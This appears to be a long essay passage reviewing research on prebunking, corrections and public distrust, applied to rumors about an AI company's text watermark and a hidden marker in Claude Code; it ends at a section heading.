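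## Warning people before a false claim reaches them

A company that plans to watermark its model's text can predict some of the rumors. In 2025 people took odd spaces in ChatGPT's text for a hidden mark, so in August 2026 some were likely to guess that Claude's watermark was also made of hidden characters. Anthropic could have explained the watermark before they heard that claim. Psychologists use the term prebunking for warning people about a false claim or a misleading technique before they encounter it. The main trials concern elections, climate change and manipulative social media posts, so their results apply to AI safeguards only by analogy.

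### A warning and a weakened example

Many prebunks draw on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the early 1960s. He studied beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as the idea that people should brush their teeth after meals. Because people never hear arguments against such a belief, they have no practice in defending it. McGuire proposed that a weak attack on the belief should, like a vaccine, help someone resist a strong one later.

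An inoculation first warns readers that someone may try to mislead them, which should make them want to defend themselves. It then presents a weakened example of the misleading argument and refutes it, so that they have a reply ready when they meet the full version.

Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, used a typical prebunking message about voter fraud. It opens with a warning that politically motivated people spread false claims about elections. It then describes how the chief executive of Cyber Ninjas, a company that reviewed the 2020 ballots in Maricopa County, Arizona, announced that 74,243 mail-in ballots had "no clear record of them being sent". The refutation is that the company's own recount confirmed Joe Biden's win, with 99 more votes for him and 261 fewer for Donald Trump.

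### One claim or a whole technique

The voter fraud text prepares people for one claim, while other prebunks teach them to recognize a manipulation technique, such as frightening language or a false choice between two options. Teaching techniques is appealing because nobody has to predict the next rumor or settle what is true about it.

*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested five videos of about 90 seconds, made with Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Each video explained one manipulation technique using harmless, humorous examples. In six experiments, 6,464 Americans watched either one of these videos or an unrelated one about freezer burn. They then rated ten invented posts, some of which used the technique while others were on similar topics but didn't use it.

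The videos widened the gap between people's ratings of manipulative and neutral posts. The gap grew by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations when people judged whether a post used the technique, by 0.10 to 0.44 when they judged whether it was trustworthy, and by 0.10 to 0.34 when they said whether they would share it. The videos therefore helped most with the skill they taught, recognizing the technique, and less with deciding what to trust or share.

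Roozenbeek and colleagues also ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched at least 30 seconds. Within a day, some of them saw one question about which technique, if any, a headline used. Viewers recognized the technique about 5 percent more often than similar users who had not seen a video. The effect was just below the minimum the researchers had decided in advance to count as meaningful. Every test headline used one of the two techniques, so someone who had started seeing manipulation everywhere would have scored well too.

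Recognizing a technique when a survey asks about it is easier than noticing it while scrolling. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) found that the skill carried over to a simulated feed only to a limited extent.

Technique prebunks can also make people doubt true warnings about AI safeguards. Someone who has learned to distrust alarming language might rightly doubt a headline warning that Claude's watermark will "follow you around". But she would have the same reason to doubt an alarmed post about the hidden marker in Claude Code, which was real. She needs facts about each mark to tell the two apart.

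### How long the protection lasts

In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) followed people for about a month after three kinds of prebunk. One was a text about how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Another was Bad News, an online game in which players spread invented misinformation and so learn six common techniques. The last was a video about emotional language. After eight or nine days, some participants also got a booster, such as the same text again.

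Of the three prebunks, only the text targeted a single claim. People who saw a misleading petition without first reading the text lowered their estimate of the scientists' agreement from 84 to 80 percent. People who read the text just before seeing the same petition raised their estimate from 85 to 92 percent. The table gives each prebunk's effect in standard deviations, compared with people who had no prebunk.

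| Prebunk | Same day | 8 or 9 days later | 29 days later | 29 days later, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about climate scientists | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Bad News game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not detectable | Not detectable |
| Video about emotional language | 0.30 | Not measured | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text lost about half its effect in the first eight days and lost much less over the next three weeks. The video results are less certain than they appear in the table, since Maertens and colleagues also report that the effect lost significance within two weeks. They cite earlier research in which prebunks about specific content had larger effects than prebunks about techniques, perhaps because specific facts are easier to remember.

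People who remembered the prebunk better were also better at resisting misinformation, and memory predicted resistance more strongly than motivation to defend themselves did. The results for video boosters also suggest that memory matters more than motivation. After 29 days, the effect was 0.44 for people reminded how emotional language works and 0.26 for people reminded that misinformation is a threat, which was hardly more than with no booster. The margins of error overlap, so this comparison is only suggestive.

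Boosters clearly improved memory, but the case for them is weaker than the paper's title implies. Reading the climate text twice did not have a significantly larger effect than reading it once, and the game's booster had no detectable effect on how people rated misinformation. A company that explained its watermark once in August should still expect many users to forget much of the explanation by September.

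### Explaining how elections are protected

The closest parallel to a watermark prebunk is a text that explains how officials protect elections. Election safeguards are also technical, most voters never see them at work, and false claims about them can damage trust in the whole system.

Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025), in *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, began with 3,772 Americans just before the 2022 midterm elections. One group read an introduction headed "Beware of False Rumors You May Hear about the 2022 Election", then four short articles adapted from a website of the US government's cybersecurity agency. The articles explained how officials protect mail-in ballots, guard drop boxes, certify voting systems and update voter lists. Each article began with a warning that some groups were misleading voters, and contrasted a "Rumor" with the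 "Reality". Another group read about Republicans who had affirmed that Biden won in 2020, and a control group read about topics such as cooking sauces.

The prebunk raised confidence in the vote counts of both 2020 and 2022 and reduced belief in widespread fraud in 2020. In the prebunk group, 75.4 percent said Biden was definitely or probably the rightful winner, compared with 71.8 percent in the control group. Among Republicans, the figures were 38.5 percent and 32.5 percent. The statements by leading Republicans worked better on that question, raising the share among Republicans to 43.8 percent.

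By December, readers of the prebunk still believed fraud was less common than the control group did, but Carey and colleagues could no longer detect a difference in confidence. Fewer people took part in the later surveys, so a small difference may have gone undetected.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 2,949 Brazilians in February 2023, weeks after supporters of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro, had stormed government buildings. The facts this time came from Brazil's electoral court. Confidence in the 2022 election was 63.4 percent among people who read the prebunk and 56.6 percent in the control group. Among the third of participants who liked Bolsonaro most, the figures were 28.2 and 20.0 percent. The prebunk also made people more likely to believe true statements about election security and less likely to believe false ones. The researchers did not survey these participants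 again later.

In both countries the prebunk combined McGuire's warning with new facts. To find out which mattered, Carey and colleagues gave Americans a similar prebunk with or without the warning in January 2023. Belief in false statements was 19.5 percent in the control group, 12.3 percent with the warning and 10.6 percent without it. Among Republicans, the figures were 41.3, 24.4 and 19.7 percent. The version without the warning also had a detectable effect on five of six measures of confidence and suspected fraud, while the version with the warning had none. But the two versions differed significantly from each other on only one of the six measures, so the warning may have been useless rather than harmful.

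Brendan Nyhan credits "novel facts about how elections are secured" with increasing trust, according to Dartmouth's *Public Trust in Elections Increases With Clear Facts* (2025). His co-author Brian Fogarty says in Notre Dame's *‘Prebunking’ false election claims may boost trust in elections* that people who hear they might be misled "can become more skeptical of the message itself". This would be a particular risk for an AI company, because warning people that its critics are misleading them could sound like an attempt to discredit those critics.

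Unlike Carey and colleagues, Linegar and colleagues showed participants a persuasive false article afterward. Their August 2024 trial assigned each of 4,293 registered US voters one of five election rumors. Half read a prebunk of their rumor, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet using facts from the same government agency, and the others read an article about remote work. Everyone then read a lightly edited article from the right-wing site Breitbart that promoted the rumor, and rated their belief in the rumor from 0 to 10.

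Belief in the rumor rose from 4.89 to 5.32 in the control group and fell from 4.85 to 4.78 among people who read the prebunk. That difference of about half a point shrank over the following week but remained significant. The benefit was larger where the Breitbart article was more persuasive. An article about outdated voter rolls raised belief by one point in the control group and by 0.05 points after the prebunk.

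Trust in the national vote count fell from 6.62 to 6.25 in the control group and from 6.69 to 6.52 among people who read the prebunk. A week later the researchers could not detect a difference between the groups. They suggest that facts can counter a specific rumor but not a broader distrust of elections. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) argues in its title that lasting gains are possible, so how long the effect lasts may depend on what people read.

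Linegar and colleagues found no sign that prebunks written with human help worked better than those Claude wrote alone. Using Claude alone, a company could respond to a new rumor within hours. But the trial measured persuasion, and a persuasive text can contain mistakes. The voter fraud prebunk, which people had reviewed, describes the changes in Maricopa County as 0.0017 percent of the votes. A shift of 360 votes out of 2.1 million is about 0.017 percent, ten times as much. A similar error in a company's account of its own watermark would give suspicious readers a good reason to doubt the rest.

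### Whether people start doubting everything

A prebunk can reduce belief in false claims by making people more suspicious of all claims. In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) argue that two popular games, Bad News and Go Viral!, had this effect. Earlier studies mostly compared average ratings, which mix up how well people tell true from false with how readily they believe anything. They reanalyzed five of those studies with a method that separates the two. When the true and false items were comparable, the games did not improve players' ability to tell them apart, but made players more likely to call any item false.

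The two effects can also occur together. For example, people might believe 60 percent of true claims and 50 percent of false ones before a prebunk, then 50 percent of true claims and 35 percent of false ones afterward. Discernment, the gap between belief in true claims and belief in false ones, would rise from 10 points to 15, even though people would now reject half of the true claims, up from 40 percent. The d′ measure that Höltervennhoff and colleagues used for AI labels would also rise, from 0.25 to 0.39.

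Whether they are better off depends on which claims they meet. If a share p of those claims is true, the change in the percentage they judge correctly is

15(1 − p) − 10p = 15 − 25p

The percentage of claims people judge correctly does not change when 60 percent of the claims are true. If half are true, it rises from 55 to 57.5 percent. If 90 percent are true, it falls from 59 to 51.5 percent, even though discernment improves by the same amount.

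Some of the true claims in August 2026 were criticisms of Anthropic, such as that users couldn't switch the watermark off. In this example, a prebunk would have made people less likely to believe these criticisms as well as the rumor about hidden characters. A company that measured only belief in the rumor would have counted the prebunk as a clear success, and might have benefited from people doubting the true criticisms.

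Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, found a similar side effect outside the games. They showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong fact-checks, tips for spotting bad information, or news reports about misinformation. In the first two countries, most of these interventions reduced belief in true statements as well as false ones. Only the American fact-checks improved discernment, lowering belief in false statements by about 0.35 points on a four-point scale and belief in true ones by at most 0.11. No intervention had a significant effect in Hong Kong, and all the effects in the United States had disappeared a week later. None of the interventions was a full inoculation, although the tips come close to a technique prebunk.

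The main reply to the concern that inoculation makes people more skeptical of all news is *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026), which reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It measured general skepticism separately from the ability to tell reliable from unreliable news, and found that both games and videos improved that ability without making people more skeptical overall. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement by the American Psychological Association, adds that some of the apparent skepticism may come from study design, for example when participants see more false items than true ones.

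These replies have not ended the dispute. Two of the researchers behind the meta-analysis, Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden, helped develop the videos it supports. In a new trial, *Re-examining the bad news game*, the critics Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) tested Bad News with true and fake Indian headlines and again found no evidence that it helped people tell them apart. An average over 33 experiments should count for more than one trial of one game, so inoculation probably does improve discernment somewhat. But a company would be unwise to assume that its own prebunk will.

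The election prebunks seem to avoid the problem, because Carey and colleagues found that participants believed true statements more and false ones less. But the true statements described protections that participants had just read about. The researchers did not report whether participants also became less willing to believe accurate criticism of how elections work, which is the side effect that matters most when a safeguard has real flaws.

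### A prebunk for a new watermark

A prebunk based on this evidence would consist mostly of new facts, refute one specific rumor, and do without a general warning about critics. It would also have to state what is wrong with the watermark, so that readers don't dismiss true complaints along with the rumor. An AI company might publish this with its first announcement:

> Text from our next model will carry a watermark. When several words would fit equally well, a secret key influences which one the model uses, and a detector with the key can find the pattern. The watermark contains no hidden characters, though you may read that it does, so deleting such characters will not affect it. You can't turn the watermark off, and it usually survives copying and light editing, though not a complete rewrite. Our detector misses many short passages, occasionally flags text that has no watermark, and can't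 prove who wrote something. We don't use the watermark to identify users, but nobody outside the company can check this yet.

The text refutes the rumor about hidden characters but not the one about tracking, which outsiders can't check. If the company called the tracking rumor a myth, any later discovery like the marker in Claude Code would discredit the whole explanation.

Admitting a safety measure's flaws in advance may reduce distrust when they appear. Linegar and colleagues cite an experiment in which a prebunk protected people against the distrust that delayed election results tend to provoke. Likewise, people told in advance that a watermark detector can miss short passages might be less suspicious when it does. But the same warning might persuade others that the watermark is not worth having, and they could be right, so acceptance of the watermark can't be the only measure of whether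 the prebunk succeeded.

None of the trials by Roozenbeek, Maertens, Carey, Linegar and their colleagues tested a prebunk about an AI safeguard, so we can only guess how well this one would work. A trial could give some people the full text, some a version without the flaws, and some an unrelated article, then show everyone a typical post about hidden characters. The researchers would need to ask people about true criticisms as well as the rumor, then ask again a month later.

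A warning about watermarks has one advantage over one about elections, because nearly every fact in it would have been new to most people in August 2026. Its disadvantage is that the facts would come from an AI company. Carey and colleagues took their facts from a government agency and could report that voting systems must pass state or federal testing programs. An AI company has no comparable test of its watermark keys to cite.

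## Correcting a false claim after it has spread

Anthropic explained its watermark on August 14, 2026, after people had been guessing about it for three days. By then, some had read that it consisted of hidden characters or tracked users, so the company had to correct those claims rather than warn people about them in advance. In most trials, corrections make people's beliefs more accurate, but the improvement often fades within weeks. These trials mostly concern health, politics and trivia, and none tested a claim about an AI safeguard.

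### How much corrections help, and for how long

Porter and Wood (2021), in *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, tested 22 fact-checks simultaneously in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. On a five-point scale, reading the false claims raised belief in them by less than 0.07 points, while the fact-checks lowered it by at least 0.59. A correction can remove more belief than the claim added because some people find the claim plausible before they read it. Many people assume that a "watermark" involves tracking, for example, so a correction might change their minds even if they never heard the rumor that it does. *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries* reports similar trials with 10,600 people, in which corrections also made beliefs more accurate.

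If answers on the five-point scale had a fairly typical standard deviation of about 1.2 points, 0.59 points is about half a standard deviation. That is close to the 0.39 and 0.48 that researchers calculated from the disputed meta-analysis of science claims. An earlier meta-analysis put the effect of corrections much higher, at 1.14 to 1.33. Chan and Albarracin note that weak results seem to be missing from the published research on corrections, perhaps because researchers avoid publishing studies in which corrections failed. Even the lower figures may therefore be somewhat too high.

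The benefit can shrink a lot and still be detectable, so two studies that seem to disagree about how long it lasts can both be right. Porter and Wood could still detect most of their effects more than two weeks later. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (Chae, Groeling and Song, 2026) reports that, among 6,983 people, the effects had largely faded within two weeks. If a 0.59-point effect halved every week, about 0.15 points would remain after two weeks, and a study with 1,000 people in each group would probably still detect it.

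Chae and colleagues also found that simple reminders to think about accuracy made corrections last longer. *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026), a summary of their study, suggests that people no longer had the correction in mind, though they had not necessarily forgotten it. Other research has found that people who forget a correction are more likely to return to the false belief. A reminder could help in either case, so a company would probably do better to repeat its explanation wherever users come across the watermark than to publish it once.

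Many corrections in August came from other users replying in the same threads. *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* (Altay, Andı and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of reply with 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. Participants rated nine real Facebook posts about COVID-19, six of them false, on a scale from 0 to 3. Some participants saw a short debunking comment under four of the false posts, with or without a link to a news organization's fact-check.

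The comments lowered belief by 0.01 to 0.16 points, and only one of the six results was statistically significant. Adding a link made no clear difference, though participants couldn't open the links. British participants' belief couldn't fall much, since the figures imply an average rating of only about 0.9 without a correction, compared with about 1.5 in India. Longer comments might have worked better, but someone who replied "that's not how it works" to a post about hidden characters probably changed few minds.

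### Whether repeating a claim spreads it

A company that denies a rumor has to mention it, and some readers will first learn of the rumor from the denial. People tend to find a statement more believable when they have met it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Some researchers therefore feared a "familiarity backfire effect", in which people later recognize the rumor but forget the denial, and so believe the rumor more than if the company had said nothing.

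The fear came largely from an unpublished study of a flyer that listed myths and facts about flu vaccines. After half an hour, readers misremembered many of the myths as facts, and they viewed the vaccine less favorably than people who hadn't seen the flyer. A later study compared that flyer with other ways of correcting flu vaccine myths. After a week, the format that set myths against facts had worked best, and a version that gave only the facts had worked worst.

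Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, tested corrections where they seemed most likely to backfire, on claims hardly anyone had heard. From 48 candidates, they chose six false and six true claims that people found unfamiliar, such as the true claim that Scotland's national animal is the unicorn. Some participants saw each false claim only once, in a post that marked it "FALSE" with a red cross. The post didn't explain why the claim was false, because the researchers wanted people to rely on familiarity.

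A week later, participants rated statements that someone who believed the false claims would tend to agree with. The table compares their average scores, from 0 to 10, with those of people who had seen neither the claims nor the corrections. A higher score means that people's reasoning was more in line with the false claims.

| Experiment | Saw nothing | Saw only the corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.06 | 5.40 |
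| 2 | 5.01 | 4.99 |
| 3 | 5.11 | 4.74 |
| 3, with a hard memory task while reading | 5.11 | 5.08 |
| All three, without the hard memory task | 5.06 | 5.01 |

The first experiment found a small backfire, the second found no effect, and the third found that the corrections helped. When the researchers asked directly about the claims, people who had seen only the corrections believed the claims slightly less on average (4.10 compared with 4.40). With 1,718 participants in total, this is good evidence that any general backfire is very small.

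One weakness of the design is that the comparison group took a single survey, while the other participants had to return after a week. In the third experiment, about a third of those who had to return didn't, so the people who came back may have differed from the comparison group in other ways.

To see what the first result would have meant for a company, suppose that a share p of its readers has already heard a rumor. In that experiment, correcting a claim people had already seen lowered their score by 0.27 (from 5.31 to 5.04), while correcting one they had never seen raised it by 0.34. The average benefit per reader would be

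0.27p − 0.34(1 − p)

which is positive only if p is above about 56 percent. On that evidence, a company should stay silent until most of its readers know the rumor. If the harm to new readers is zero, as the three experiments together suggest, a correction helps on average however few people have heard the rumor.

Among people who had never heard the claim, the bare corrections in the second experiment lowered scores from 5.01 to 3.65 when people answered right away, but the benefit was gone a week later. A company that denies an obscure rumor without giving a reason therefore probably does little harm and little lasting good.

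### Denials that readers doubt

The evidence is less reassuring when readers distrust the correction. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (Prike, Blackley and colleagues, 2023) started from an experiment in which a denial backfired. Readers were told that a car "was not blue" when nobody had said it was, and then relied more on the idea that it was blue. The experiment used only one story, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when the same researchers used a wider range of stories.

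Prike and colleagues wrote short news reports that each denied a claim that would have explained the main event. In one, a football club leaves out its star player, and the chairman says this "was not due to a failed drug test". Some participants had read about the drug test earlier in the report, while others learned of it only from the denial. In the first experiment, with 276 people, denials did not backfire. In the second, with 604 people, denying a claim that the report had not already mentioned reduced reliance on it by about half a standard deviation at first, but had no detectable effect after a week.

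The researchers had removed two stories before the second experiment, the football story and one about a government's budget deficit, because they thought readers would doubt the denials. These were also the only two stories in the first experiment where people who read just the denial mentioned the false cause more often than people who read neither the claim nor the denial, though the researchers did not test whether the difference was more than chance. For a third experiment, they deliberately chose stories that invited doubt and found mixed evidence of a backfire.

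A chairman denying that his player failed a drug test and an AI company denying that its watermark tracks people both have an obvious reason to deny the claim, whether or not it is true. But if a company denies that its text contains hidden characters, anyone can check by inspecting the text. The main risk of mentioning an obscure rumor therefore seems to come from denials that readers have to take on trust.

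More recent reviews generally support repeating a false claim to correct it. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* finds less reason to worry about corrections backfiring than researchers had thought, and reports that repetition increases belief less when people see a sign that the claim is false. *A focus shift in the evaluation of misinformation interventions* points out that a correction can still give the people who spread a claim a larger audience and adopt their framing. Anthropic could have said that its watermark contains no hidden characters without linking to the developers who sold tools for removing them.

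### What a correction should contain

*Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* reports that a correction works better if it offers another explanation as well as saying that the claim is false. Longer corrections of this kind also seem to work better than single sentences. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* similarly recommends explaining in detail why a claim is false, and finds that a correction's tone makes little difference.

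Anthropic could use any of these approaches to correct the claim that watermarking makes Claude's writing worse. It could simply say that quality has not changed, add evidence such as Google's comparison of users' ratings, or explain that the watermark only replaces the source of random choices that Claude was already making. The explanation is probably the most useful because it also lets readers judge new claims. For example, someone who understands it can work out why the watermark has little effect where only one word fits.

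Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) report in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* that a correction's layout seems to matter less than its content. But leaving out the false claim is probably a mistake. In *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, corrections that showed both the false headline and the true one reduced false beliefs for longest, largely because people were better at recognizing later that the headline had been corrected.

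Explanations also help with conspiracy theories, which are more like the suspicion of secret tracking than a false headline is. *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* (Dolan, 2026) describes a meta-analysis in which fact-checks and alternative explanations modestly reduced belief in conspiracy theories. But researchers normally test corrections of theories that the evidence contradicts, and nobody outside Anthropic can check the tracking claim.

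### Who should give it

Altay and colleagues point out that when researchers vary only the source of a correction, its content usually matters more than its source. In one such experiment, corrections from the World Health Organization and from anonymous Facebook users had similar effects. Comparisons between studies suggest that experts correct false claims better than other people do, but the experts may also have written better corrections.

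*Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits* reports a preregistered experiment in which people believed a correction more, and the original claim less, when the source seemed expert and honest. Corrections labeled as fact-checks also worked better than those presented as scientific disagreements. The paper recommends that corrections come from experts without vested interests, but the experiment did not test a company correcting a rumor about its own product.

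The source of a correction probably matters most when readers can't judge its content themselves. A stranger can correct the claim about hidden characters by showing people how to look for them. Anthropic knows how it assigns its keys, but it has the most to gain from reassuring people. A regulator could explain that European law requires companies to make AI text detectable, but not to identify users. The regulator could not vouch for Anthropic's keys without inspecting them, and people who dislike the law may not consider it neutral.

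Independent writers have explained the method well but cannot confirm how Anthropic uses it. Stellman's *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (2026) includes an interactive program that lets readers try the detection logic. Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) shows a 55-word paragraph in which eight words could easily have been different. In the watermarked version, seven of the eight match the key, compared with four in ordinary text. If each word had an even chance of matching, ordinary text would also reach seven or more matches about once in 28 tries (9 cases out of 256), so a paragraph this short proves little. Every says its example is only an illustration, because Anthropic has not published its exact settings.

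Critics of a company may be the most persuasive people to correct a false claim about it, because readers don't expect them to defend it. In the American election trial, statements by leading Republicans that Joe Biden had won in 2020 persuaded more Republicans than an explanation of election security did. Similarly, Thereallo, who had published an analysis of the hidden marker in Claude Code, also told readers that it was not malicious, though nobody measured whether this changed anyone's mind.

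In a post on August 11, the blogger John Gruber speculated that the watermark might consist of invisible characters. Five days later, he told his readers that it did not, in a second post titled *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (Gruber, 2026). Corrections tend to work better when they come from whoever made the false claim, so this post may have corrected that belief among his readers more effectively than Anthropic's article did. But, as its title suggests, the post did not present the watermark as any more acceptable.

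### Asking an AI about an AI safeguard

Users can also ask a chatbot whether the rumors are true. People don't seem to reject a correction just because a machine produced it. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement on health misinformation cites evidence that corrections worked equally well whether they appeared to come from an algorithm or from another user. In the trial of election prebunks, texts Claude wrote alone worked about as well as texts that people helped write. A chatbot can also respond to a user's particular worry, which may be about losing a client rather than being traced.

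Claude has no inside information about its own watermark. Separate software applies the key, so Claude has no access to it and can't tell whether other customers have a different key. It can explain the published method, but when a user asks about tracking, it can only repeat what Anthropic has said. A model trained before August 2026 might have no information about the watermark unless it searched the web.

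A rival company has no reason to protect Anthropic, but its chatbot has no more information about the keys, and the company might benefit from the suspicion. Any chatbot is most credible on this subject when it suggests a check that users can do without it, such as looking for hidden characters in a text editor. When nobody can check a claim, a more persuasive chatbot could be worse, because it would reassure people equally well whether or not the reassurance was true.

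### Anthropic's explanation of August 14

No published study has measured whether Anthropic's article changed what people believed, but much of its content matched what has worked in trials of other corrections. It answered specific questions, denied that the watermark used hidden characters, and explained where the mark was instead.

Anthropic's central explanation is an analogy with playing Monopoly without dice. The players pick a random place in the digits of pi, such as the 1,012,845th digit, and use the digits from there on as their rolls. The moves are as unpredictable to the players as they would be with dice, but someone who knows pi could look at the moves afterward and work out that the players had probably used it.

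The analogy is useful for addressing the complaint about quality because it shows how a hidden pattern can exist without making the game worse. It is less useful for explaining detection. Anyone can look up the digits of pi, but the watermark's key is secret. A player's move also reveals the roll exactly, so 20 matching moves would leave almost no doubt. A word on a page reveals much less about the random choice behind it, so a detector can miss the watermark even in a passage of several hundred words.

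A skeptical reader could also understand the analogy and still wonder whether Anthropic tracks its users. If the manufacturer gave each household its own starting digit, it could tell from a record of the moves which family had played. Giving each customer a separate watermark key would work in much the same way.

Anthropic also admitted its watermark's limits, such as poor detection on short passages. It corrected both of August's contradictory claims about removal by distinguishing light editing from a complete rewrite. These admissions may have made the rest of the article more believable, since a company has little reason to invent weaknesses in its own product. But Anthropic gave no error rates, and it didn't mention that a watermark can make repeated answers to the same prompt more alike.

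Readers had to take the most reassuring statements on trust. Anthropic published no data from its internal quality tests. It also cited Google's studies, but these tested Google's models, and Google had its own interest in the result. The promised detector was not yet available, so people could not run their own tests that day.

On tracking, Anthropic wrote that nothing in the watermark "or its key" would let anyone recover information about a user. This is more specific than saying that the text contains no personal data, because it would be false if the company gave each customer a separate key. An auditor or a leaked document could therefore show that Anthropic had misled people. The denial deserves a little more trust than a vague one would, but it still comes from the company under suspicion, and Prike and colleagues' results suggest that skeptical readers may not find it reassuring.

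Gruber's post shows that a correction can fix a factual error and still not win the reader over. He wrote that he had guessed the watermark used hidden characters because Anthropic had promised on its help page that the mark "doesn't change the meaning, quality, or readability" of Claude's response. He took this literally, and hidden characters would fit the description because they leave every word unchanged. He learned from the August 14 article that the watermark works through word choice, and he accepted this but concluded that the help page had misled him.

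Tests of the published method don't support the idea that it makes prose worse, so Gruber may be wrong about quality. But he also objects to a writing tool choosing any word to leave a clue about where the text came from. He learned that Claude's watermark does this from the same explanation that corrected his guess, and more evidence about quality would not answer his objection.

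## When distrust is reasonable and what outside checks can settle

Anthropic explained how its watermark works but gave people very little they could check. Nemecek and colleagues consider this the real cause of the August reaction. They argue that an uncheckable system produces contradictory objections, untested removal tools and canceled subscriptions, and that these are "not what public misunderstanding produces". If they are right, a company that wants people to accept its watermark should put less effort into explaining it and more into letting outsiders inspect it.

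### How much secrecy explains

The argument fits the tracking claim best, because outsiders can't see how Anthropic assigns its keys. Nemecek and colleagues say that the company and its critics are in the same position, since neither can prove its case. But the critics are slightly better placed, because a leak or an outside test could prove them right, while no outside test could clear Anthropic. Anthropic therefore has a strong reason to want an audit if its denial is true.

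The argument is less convincing for the claim that watermarking makes writing worse. Google had published its test results and code in 2024, though Nemecek and colleagues acknowledge that the public discussion largely lacked such evidence. Google's tests did not cover Claude's settings, so some doubt was fair. But people who were sure that the watermark must spoil prose were contradicting published evidence that most of them had probably never heard of.

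Secrecy also can't explain why people reacted so differently to Google's and Anthropic's similar watermarks. Gemini's text had carried one since 2024, and outsiders had no more access to Google's keys than to Anthropic's, but Nemecek and colleagues note that Google's watermark got far less attention. Anthropic's users may have reacted more strongly because they had just learned of the hidden marker in Claude Code, or because the company announced the watermark before explaining it, but nobody has measured how much either mattered.

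Nemecek and colleagues did not question the people who objected to the watermark, so their paper can't show what caused the reaction. Researchers could test the paper's explanation more directly by giving some Claude users only Anthropic's account and telling others that an independent auditor had confirmed it, then comparing the two groups' objections. If secrecy was the main cause, the second group should object much less.

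### Distrust and lack of knowledge

Researchers who study public attitudes to science have argued over a similar question for decades. They use the term "deficit model" for the view that people distrust a technology because they know too little about it, and that teaching them the facts should therefore win their acceptance.

The sociologist Brian Wynne criticized this view after studying sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northwest England. Fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster had contaminated their land, and the government restricted sales of their sheep. Officials expected the restrictions to last about three weeks, but scientists had misjudged how radioactive caesium behaves in the local soil, and the restrictions went on for years. The farmers also remembered official secrecy about a 1957 fire at the nearby Windscale nuclear site. Wynne argued that the farmers were judging the institutions'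 past conduct as well as the science, and had good reasons for their distrust.

Suspicion of tracking fits Wynne's account fairly well. A user could understand the watermark's mathematics and still not know how Anthropic assigns its keys, and the company's past conduct is relevant to whether she should believe its denial of tracking. Wynne's account fits the complaint about quality less well. Cumbrian farmers knew things about their land and flocks that the scientists had overlooked, but most people who predicted worse prose had no comparable knowledge of watermarks. The deficit model may describe their mistake reasonably well.

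The philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which depends on whether someone is honest, competent and reliable. She argues that more trust is a poor goal in itself, because trusting people who don't deserve it is a mistake. People need evidence to judge who deserves it. By that standard, a campaign that persuaded every user that the watermark tracks nobody would do harm if the watermark did track people.

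Publishing more documents might not help, since few people could assess a technical description of how a company manages its keys. Most users would have to rely on someone who could assess it and had no stake in the conclusion.

### What one hidden marker is evidence of

A simple calculation can show how far the marker in Claude Code should raise suspicion of the watermark. Suppose that one company in ten is willing to mark its users' data secretly, and that such a company does so in half its products. At the other nine, a secret marker gets into only 2 percent of products, perhaps because one team acts on its own. These numbers are invented. Before anyone has found a marker, the chance that a given product contains one is

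0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 6.8 percent

Once someone finds a marker in one of a company's products, the chance that it is one of the willing companies rises from 10 percent to 73.5 percent (0.05 / 0.068). The chance of a marker in a second product is then

0.735 × 0.50 + 0.265 × 0.02 = 37 percent

But the marker in Claude Code only sorted some requests into groups, while separate watermark keys would single out every customer and contradict a written denial. Susser and colleagues also consider personalized watermarks much less realistic for text than for images or video, because text leaves less room for a strong signal. Suppose a willing company has a 10 percent chance of tracking customers this way, and any other company has a 0.5 percent chance. The discovery in Claude Code would then raise the estimated chance of tracking fivefold, from about 1.5 percent to 7.5 percent, but tracking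 would still be unlikely.

The result depends heavily on how rare secret markers are. If the other nine companies hid markers in 20 percent of their products, finding one would be weak evidence about the company responsible, raising the chance of a second marker only from 23 percent to 27 percent.

A denial hardly changes these figures, because a company that tracked its customers would probably deny it too. An audit could change them a lot. If an auditor would detect separate keys nine times out of ten when they existed, and would never report them when they didn't, a clean result would reduce the 7.5 percent to about 0.8 percent, which is lower than the figure before anyone found the marker in Claude Code.

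### Matched outputs and disclosed settings

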